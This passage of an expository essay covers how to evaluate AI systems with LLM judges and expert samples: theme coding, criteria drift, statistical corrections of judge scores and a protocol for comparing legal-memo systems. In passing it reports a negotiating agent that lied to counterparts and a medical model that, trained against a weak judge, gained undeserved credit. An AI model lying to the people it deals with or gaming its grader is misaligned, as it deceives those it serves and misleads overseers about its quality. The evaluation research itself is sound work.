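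Assigning a known code is easier than interpreting what someone meant. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026), five models wrote one-sentence interpretations of 712 excerpts from interviews with maths teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, already an old model, judged all of them, and trained people rated 60. The judge's ranking of the five models correlated with the people's at .60, which could easily be chance with so few models (*p* = .28).

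The individual disagreements are more informative than the correlation. One interviewer said, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", and a model wrote that the interviewer was astonished. People rated this interpretation 4.89 out of 5. The judge gave it the equivalent of 2 for faithfulness because the astonishment was "not explicitly stated". Another speaker said only, "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay", and a model interpreted this as a description of extensive experience as an educator. People rated that interpretation 2.22, while the judge gave it 5. On coherence, the judge gave 59 of the 60 interpretations full marks.

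Han and colleagues recommend using judge models to eliminate the weakest models, because the judge and the people agreed on the bottom two. But one of those two, Gemini 2.5 Pro, often broke off mid-sentence, which is easy to spot.

Models may also miss the most serious patterns when they choose their own themes. In a test of VibeCheck, Dunlap and colleagues compared the traits it identified with ten differences that human annotators had found between answers by people and by GPT-3.5. The program found most of them, including tone and length, but missed that GPT-3.5 made up facts and took questions too literally. A reader can judge tone from the text alone, but has to know or look up the facts to recognise an invented one. A model with the same weakness would describe a legal memo's style well but miss that it cites a fake precedent.

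These reading models are all old, and current ones may do better. On this evidence, a model is more useful for counting a theme that people have defined and checked than for choosing the themes.

### Keeping a synthesis honest

The findings can depend on which transcripts the evaluator reads. An evaluator who read only the four worst desk negotiations would conclude that the agent gives away its limit but would miss its lies, which all occurred in successful negotiations. Random sampling prevents this kind of selection, but a small sample can miss rare faults. If a fault occurs in 5% of transcripts, a random sample of ten will contain no example about 60% of the time, and it takes about 60 transcripts to reduce that chance to 5%. Evaluators can also read a separate sample of extreme cases, as long as they don't use it to estimate how common a behavior is.

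Qualitative researchers also keep an *audit trail*, a record of how they chose the material, which passages they coded and how their definitions changed. Other people can use this record to find bad interpretations, although it doesn't prevent them. Docent's analysis plans provide part of an audit trail by keeping each step's inputs, prompts and outputs.

Vivid cases can mislead readers even when the sample is random. In Anthropic's market, one agent bought its owner a second, identical snowboard. A report that opened with this memorable case could make careless buying look typical. Writers can guard against this by giving a count with every quotation and looking just as hard for cases where the agent behaved well.

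Other themes are so vague that they fit any data. "The agent sometimes concedes too quickly" is true of almost every negotiator. Even a specific theme will fit the transcripts that suggested it, so it needs to be tested on new ones. The evaluator could define the theme, give new transcripts from two agents to a reader who doesn't know which is which, and check whether the reader finds it more often in the transcripts of the agent it is meant to describe. VibeCheck similarly tests its traits on new pairs of answers.

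Counts should also be reported with confidence intervals. If four of ten random transcripts show the agent revealing its limit, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 12% to 74%. With 40 out of 100, it narrows to about 30% to 50%. These intervals account for sampling error but not for coding mistakes, so the evaluator should also report how well independent coders agreed.

Independent coders also matter because a summary tends to hide disagreement. Writing that the Thai bar examiners mostly accepted the reasoning in the three disputed essays would be accurate, but it would omit the examiner who considered that reasoning close to worthless. If two people code separately before they talk, their disagreements are on record and the report can describe both readings.

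A second model is a weaker safeguard. Baranski and colleagues found that adding models improved agreement with the assistants only modestly, which they attribute to biases the models share. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns that when models check other models, their verdicts can become consistent with each other while drifting from human judgement.

The human evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied on surface cues such as length and the number of references, merged separate criteria into a few broad impressions, and disagreed from one round to the next. Requiring a quoted passage for each code makes such habits easier to detect.

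### Turning a theme into a rubric item

Once a theme has passed these checks, an evaluator can turn it into a criterion that a judge model can score. For example, "Gives away the client's limit" might become "Tells the seller the client's maximum price before the seller has made an offer", with a penalty of 8 points. The definition should include borderline examples. "I can go up to $100" counts, while "I was hoping to pay about $70" doesn't. The judge also needs to see the client's instructions.

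Docent's documentation describes the same step. Transluce says its tools turn fuzzy behaviours such as "sycophancy" (flattering or agreeing with users too readily) into a detailed decision procedure that a judge can apply. Agreeing on the definition can be the hardest part, and Transluce acknowledges in a talk, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, that even people find it difficult. For stories, *Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025) gives a model critiques from different rating levels and asks it to condense them into one rubric. This is quick, but like any summary, the rubric could omit differences in taste.

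Two people should then apply the new item to fresh transcripts, and the evaluator should compare the judge's verdicts with theirs. The evaluator should also test whether the item affects the judge's verdicts at all. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of rubric criteria for 1,000 medical conversations while leaving the answers unchanged, so every verdict should have flipped. Only 16.8% of Gemma's verdicts and 32.2% of Llama's did. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, but that is unlikely to explain so many failures.

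A good item should also identify something that matters. Harvard's Program on Negotiation describes ACE, a coaching system that flags common negotiating mistakes and gives feedback on them. Its designers based their scheme of mistakes on negotiation data and experts' advice. In an experiment, people who got this feedback after one negotiation improved significantly more in the next than people who got no feedback or another kind. This supports the scheme in a way that agreement between coders can't, because it shows that acting on the feedback led to better negotiating.

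### Criteria that change as graders read

Reading outputs also changes what graders look for. Shankar and colleagues named this *criteria drift* in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They watched nine practitioners build automatic checks for a system that picked out well-known people and organisations in tweets. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two at first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns.

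The first kind of change can be a discovery, but the second is more troubling because these graders were adjusting the standard to what the system produced. One grader also admitted to failing an output he didn't think was bad, only to be consistent with his earlier grades. With either kind of change, the early and late grades don't measure quite the same thing.

More time might not solve the problem. The researchers argue that criteria may never settle because they depend on the outputs being reviewed, much as courts keep refining legal standards as new cases arrive. Their evidence comes from nine people who each spent at most 40 minutes on a simple task. But *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern among 12 practitioners who refined a model's scores for essays, résumés, products or patients. One of them wondered, "are these criteria ever going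 to be exhaustive?"

Chopra and colleagues built Attune, a tool that compares texts and derives criteria from the comparisons. People can then edit the criteria. Eight experts from fields including law tried it and quickly came to trust the criteria. This is a mixed result, because plausible criteria can be wrong or incomplete.

A benchmark needs a fixed rubric for its scores to be comparable. An evaluator can revise the criteria while reading a first batch of outputs, then fix them and grade a fresh batch from every system. If a later system fails in a new way, the evaluator can add a criterion, but then has to regrade the older systems' outputs. Otherwise the new system could score lower only because the older ones were never graded on that criterion.

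## How far can a small set of expert judgements correct a judge model?

Even with fixed criteria, most evaluators can't afford to have experts grade every output. Instead, they can have a judge model grade every output and experts grade a random sample. The sample shows how often and in which direction the judge errs, and the evaluator uses this to correct the judge's overall score. Epidemiologists do the same when they estimate how many people have a disease from an imperfect test, using how often the test misses the disease and how often it gives a false alarm.

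### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose a judge passes 80% of a system's memos. On a sample that lawyers have also graded, it passes 95% of the memos they consider good (its *sensitivity*) and fails 60% of those they consider bad (its *specificity*). A formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 then gives the share of good memos:

true pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

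The first system's true pass rate is (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1), or about 73%. The judge also passes 80% of a second system's memos, but that system's bad memos are more plausible, and the judge fails only 40% of them. Its true pass rate is 0.20/0.35, or about 57%. Both systems get the same raw score from the judge, although the first writes about 16 more good memos in every hundred.

The correction applies only to the total. About 11 of the 80 memos that the judge passed for the first system are bad, but the formula doesn't identify which ones.

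The correction also magnifies sampling error, because it divides by a number smaller than one. If lawyers grade 100 of the first system's memos and the judge grades 1,000 others, the 95% interval around 73% is about ±12 percentage points. The lawyers' 100 grades alone would give ±9, so the evaluator would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out when this correction beats using the expert grades alone. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad memos has to be right at least 85% of the time if half the memos are good, and at least 89% of the time if 80% are good. They tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena and none was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

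*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of papers in Nature journals, applies the correction. GPT-5.4 decided whether points from different reviews were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, its sensitivity was 87% and its specificity 97%, and the researchers used these rates to correct its counts for 65,704 pairs. If GPT-5.4 had called 3% of the pairs similar, the corrected rate would have been about zero, because a specificity of 97% means that it wrongly calls 3% of dissimilar pairs similar. The specificity was estimated from only 94 pairs, so a corrected rate near zero would be very uncertain.

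### Correcting an average grade

For grades on a scale, evaluators can use *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It takes the judge's average on the work that only the judge graded, then adds the experts' average minus the judge's average on the sample that both graded. Suppose the judge gives 2,000 memos an average of 74 out of 100. Lawyers and the judge both grade another 50, and the lawyers' average is 69 while the judge's is 75. The corrected average is 74 + (69 − 75) = 68.

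The judge's average score over 2,000 memos is precise, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from estimating the gap between the judge's scores and the experts'. Fifty memos are enough to measure that gap well if the judge always scores about six points too high, but not if it scores 20 points too high on one memo and eight too low on the next.

With a poor judge, the correction can add more noise than it removes. A later version, PPI++, therefore gives the judge a weight λ:

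corrected average = experts' average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on the rest − judge's average on the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge's grades. The program uses the λ that gives the narrowest interval. The table assumes a standard deviation of 10 points for both the lawyers' grades and the judge's. The lawyers' 50 grades alone would give an interval of ±2.8 points.

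| Correlation between judge and lawyers | Original method | With the best weight | Value of the 50 expert grades, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| .9 | ±1.3 | ±1.3 | 263 grades |
| .8 | ±1.8 | ±1.7 | 139 grades |
| .6 | ±2.5 | ±2.2 | 78 grades |
| .4 | ±3.1 | ±2.5 | 60 grades |

The last column multiplies 50 by 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation. This is the most the judge can contribute, however many memos it grades. In the German benchmark BenGER, the judge's grades had a correlation of .76 with the reviewers' average, so each reviewed solution would be worth at most 2.4 reviewed solutions without the judge. For solutions written by language models, the correlation was .64, which would lower that limit to 1.7.

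Prediction-powered inference also works for pass-or-fail grades. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large samples, it is more precise than the formula based on sensitivity and specificity. In the example with 100 lawyers' grades and a 73% pass rate, it gives a margin of about ±8 percentage points, or ±7 with the best weight, instead of ±12.

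As Lee, Zeng and colleagues emphasise, an advantage of the older formula is that it still works if the sample contains a different share of good memos from the rest, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Prediction-powered inference needs a random sample of the memos that the evaluator wants to score. Suppose an evaluator deliberately collects equal numbers of good and bad memos to study the first judge's mistakes. The judge passes 67.5% of them, 17.5 points too many. Prediction-powered inference would subtract those 17.5 points from the 80% and give 62.5%, when the truth is 73%.

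### Why the saving is at most a factor of two for strong systems

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on how far a judge model can reduce the number of expert grades needed. The main theorem covers pass-or-fail grades, a random sample of expert grades, and correction methods that are right on average and use only the judge's and experts' grades. If the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated system succeeds, adding the judge's grades at most halves the number of expert grades needed for an equally precise estimate of the system's success rate.

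The limit arises because a strong system rarely fails, so the judge's mistakes become as common as the failures it is meant to count. Suppose a judge is right about 90% of memos, whether they are good or bad. If a system writes 50 good memos and 50 bad ones, the judge marks 50 as bad, and 45 of those really are. Each expert grade combined with the judge's verdicts is then worth about 2.8 grades used alone. If a better system writes 90 good memos and ten bad ones, the same judge marks 18 as bad, but only nine of those are, and each expert grade is worth about 1.6. The judge agrees with the experts 90% of the time in both cases, so a high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that the judge greatly reduces the number of expert grades needed.

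A new system may also be right where the judge is wrong. Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers as the key for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Llama had answered 79% of the questions correctly, but scoring with its key ranked the ten best systems very inaccurately, because a system lost a mark whenever it correctly answered a question that Llama had got wrong.

In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, a judge could more than halve the number of trusted labels needed only when the best models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the probability that a judge assigned to an answer, instead of a plain right or wrong, always helped, but it still didn't more than halve the number for systems about as strong as the judge. Newer judges don't remove this limit by themselves, because the limit in the theorem depends on how strong the judge is relative to the system it grades, and a developer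 testing its best model has no stronger judge to use.

The limit is higher when grading is easier than doing the work. If the judge makes only a quarter as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises to eight. Some legal grading may be easier in this way, such as checking that a memo covers the listed covenants, but deciding whether the memo's advice is sound may take as much legal ability as writing it.

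*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) extends the limit to comparisons of two systems. It points out that two versions of an agent usually succeed and fail on the same tasks, which leaves few differences for the judge to detect. Suppose two systems each write 80% good memos, and a judge is right about 90% of the time. When estimating one system's pass rate, each expert grade combined with the judge's grades is worth about 2.1 expert grades alone. When estimating the difference between the systems, each pair of expert grades is worth only about 1.5 pairs, if the systems' successes correlate at .6 and the judge's errors on the two are unrelated. The judge helps more if it makes the same mistake on both memos for a task, because the mistakes then cancel.

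There are some ways around the limit. The same paper notes that using the judge's probabilities, or the verdicts of several judges, can work better than using a single verdict. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds information about the judge's error rates into the estimate and lets those rates vary between kinds of output. Such outside information can reduce the number of expert grades needed, but someone has to show that it holds for the system being tested.

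### Corrections that don't transfer

Measuring a judge's sensitivity and specificity once and reusing them for every system would save a lot of expert time, but it works only if the judge makes the same mistakes on every system. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on multiple-choice questions, where the true scores are known. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows each method's estimate of that lead when Mistral Large was the judge.

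| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One sensitivity and specificity for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate sensitivity and specificity | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Separate PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong ranking look more certain. Mistral could barely tell Gemma's right answers from wrong ones. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.09, compared with 1.38 for Qwen. A judge that guesses would get 1. PPI++ picked the right winner but overstated the lead so much that its confidence interval missed the true value.

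On maths questions, the two systems were practically tied, and the judge's accuracy didn't clearly differ between them. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero, while PPI++ put it 0.9 points behind, with an interval that included the true difference. So an evaluator comparing two systems needs expert grades for both.

How well a correction works also depends on the kind of task. Usami and colleagues found that a judge with a good overall result was weak on precise instructions, and an average correction would have hidden this. A correction can also become outdated as the judged model is trained. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a medical model against a weak judge, a growing share of the credit it gained was undeserved, so error rates measured before training would have been far too low afterwards.

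Correcting a judge model with expert grades also brings the experts' own errors into the score. If the lawyers in the sample favour long memos, the corrected score will be biased towards them too. On the disputed essays from the Thai bar exam, an evaluator who hired the strict examiner would lower most judge models' averages by about five points out of 10, while one who hired either of the other two would hardly change them. Grading more essays would narrow the interval around each corrected average but would not bring the averages closer together.

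### When several grades are reasonable

Both corrections assume that each memo has one right grade. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a grader thinks more than one grade is reasonable but has to choose one. People and models may choose different grades even when they would accept the same ones.

Suppose that of 100 memos, 60 are clearly good, 20 are clearly bad and 20 could reasonably pass or fail. When lawyers have to choose, they pass the doubtful ones. Judge A sorts the memos into the same three groups as the lawyers but fails the doubtful ones, so it agrees with the lawyers on 80 memos. Judge B passes the doubtful ones but gets ten of the clear cases wrong, so it agrees on 90. The usual validation, which picks the judge with the highest agreement, would select judge B even though it is the only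 one that got any clear cases wrong.

The remedy is to ask both the lawyers and the judge model to mark every grade they consider reasonable, and to compare these *response sets*. The person using the scores can then decide how to treat doubtful memos. A firm that screens memos before they go to clients would probably treat them as failures, whatever grade the lawyers chose when forced to pick one.

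Guerdan and colleagues compared eight judge models, all now old, on 11 rating tasks. On a task about toxic comments, Mistral Small ranked best when measured against response sets, which include every answer a grader would accept, but second to last when graders had to choose one answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on the forced-choice measure, but its decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were. The human ratings were all forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often people would also have accepted another answer. The results show that rankings can reverse, but the size of the reversals depends on that assumption.

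The paper's simplest recommendation is to add an option such as "either view is defensible" and tell graders when to use it. For evaluators who already have forced-choice ratings, collecting both forced choices and response sets for about 100 items worked almost as well as having response sets for all of them. The method needs a fixed list of options, so it doesn't cover scores from 0 to 100.

### A protocol for two systems and 200 memos

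Suppose systems A and B have each written a memo for each of a law firm's 200 assignments, and the firm wants to know which system's memos its lawyers would prefer. The lawyers first try out the grading instructions on about 20 other assignments, agree on what counts as a better memo, and then stop changing the criteria.

The judge compares the two memos for each of the 200 assignments, in both orders. This sorts the assignments into those where A won twice, those where B won twice and those where the verdict changed with the order. The firm draws half of each group at random, which gives the lawyers 100 pairs to compare. It hides the systems' names and gives both memos the same layout, and the lawyers choose before they see the judge's verdict, as Nagl advises for exams.

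A sample drawn this way has the same mix of judge verdicts as the full set, so the judge's average on the sample equals its average on all 200 pairs. The correction is therefore zero, and the lawyers' plain win rate is already the best estimate. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), which studied fixed sets of outputs, similarly recommends first using the judge's scores to organise a simple human sample, then adding a more elaborate correction only if the improvement justifies the extra effort.

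If the judge's choices correlate at .5 with the lawyers', the interval is about ±9 percentage points, compared with ±10 for 100 pairs drawn without the judge's help. Having the lawyers compare about 14 more pairs would narrow the interval by the same amount. The judge would help more if the firm had thousands of assignments, but with 200, most of the precision has to come from the lawyers.

With 100 comparisons, the firm has about a 90% chance of detecting a difference if lawyers would prefer A's memo 65% of the time, but only about a 60% chance if they would prefer it 60% of the time. Reading all 200 pairs raises the second figure to about 80%. The firm should decide in advance whether to read the rest if the first 100 give an unclear result, because stopping as soon as one system pulls ahead makes it more likely to mistake a lucky lead for a real difference.

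A second lawyer independently reads 40 of the 100 pairs. These are chosen at random, because choosing the pairs on which the first lawyer disagreed with the judge would correct the first lawyer's mistakes only where doing so helps the judge. Forty pairs give a rough estimate of how often the lawyers agree. If they agree on 70% of the pairs, the interval runs from about 55% to 85%. Two lawyers are also too few for the alternative annotator test, which needs at least three graders. At half an hour each, the two lawyers' 140 readings take 70 hours.

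For every memo, the lawyers also record whether it is fit to send after ordinary review, unfit, or defensible either way, since the winner of a comparison may still be unusable. The firm then reports:

- the lawyers' win rate with its interval, beside the judge's raw win rate;
- how often the judge chose A when the lawyers did, and B when they did, because a large difference means that the judge favours one system;
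- how often the two lawyers agreed, and how many memos they called defensible either way;
- each system's share of unfit memos, and the win rate for each type of assignment;
- the judge's exact version and prompt, and how the firm drew the sample.

If several assignments come from the same client file, they should be treated as one cluster when the interval is calculated, as Zhu does with answers to the same question.

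If the lawyers prefer A in 62 of the 100 pairs, the interval runs from about 53% to 71% and the firm can rank A first. If they prefer A in 55, the interval runs from 46% to 64% and the firm cannot report a ranking, even if the judge preferred A in 70% of all pairs. Fiedler advises evaluators in this position to make a weaker claim rather than look for the estimator that gives the most favourable answer.
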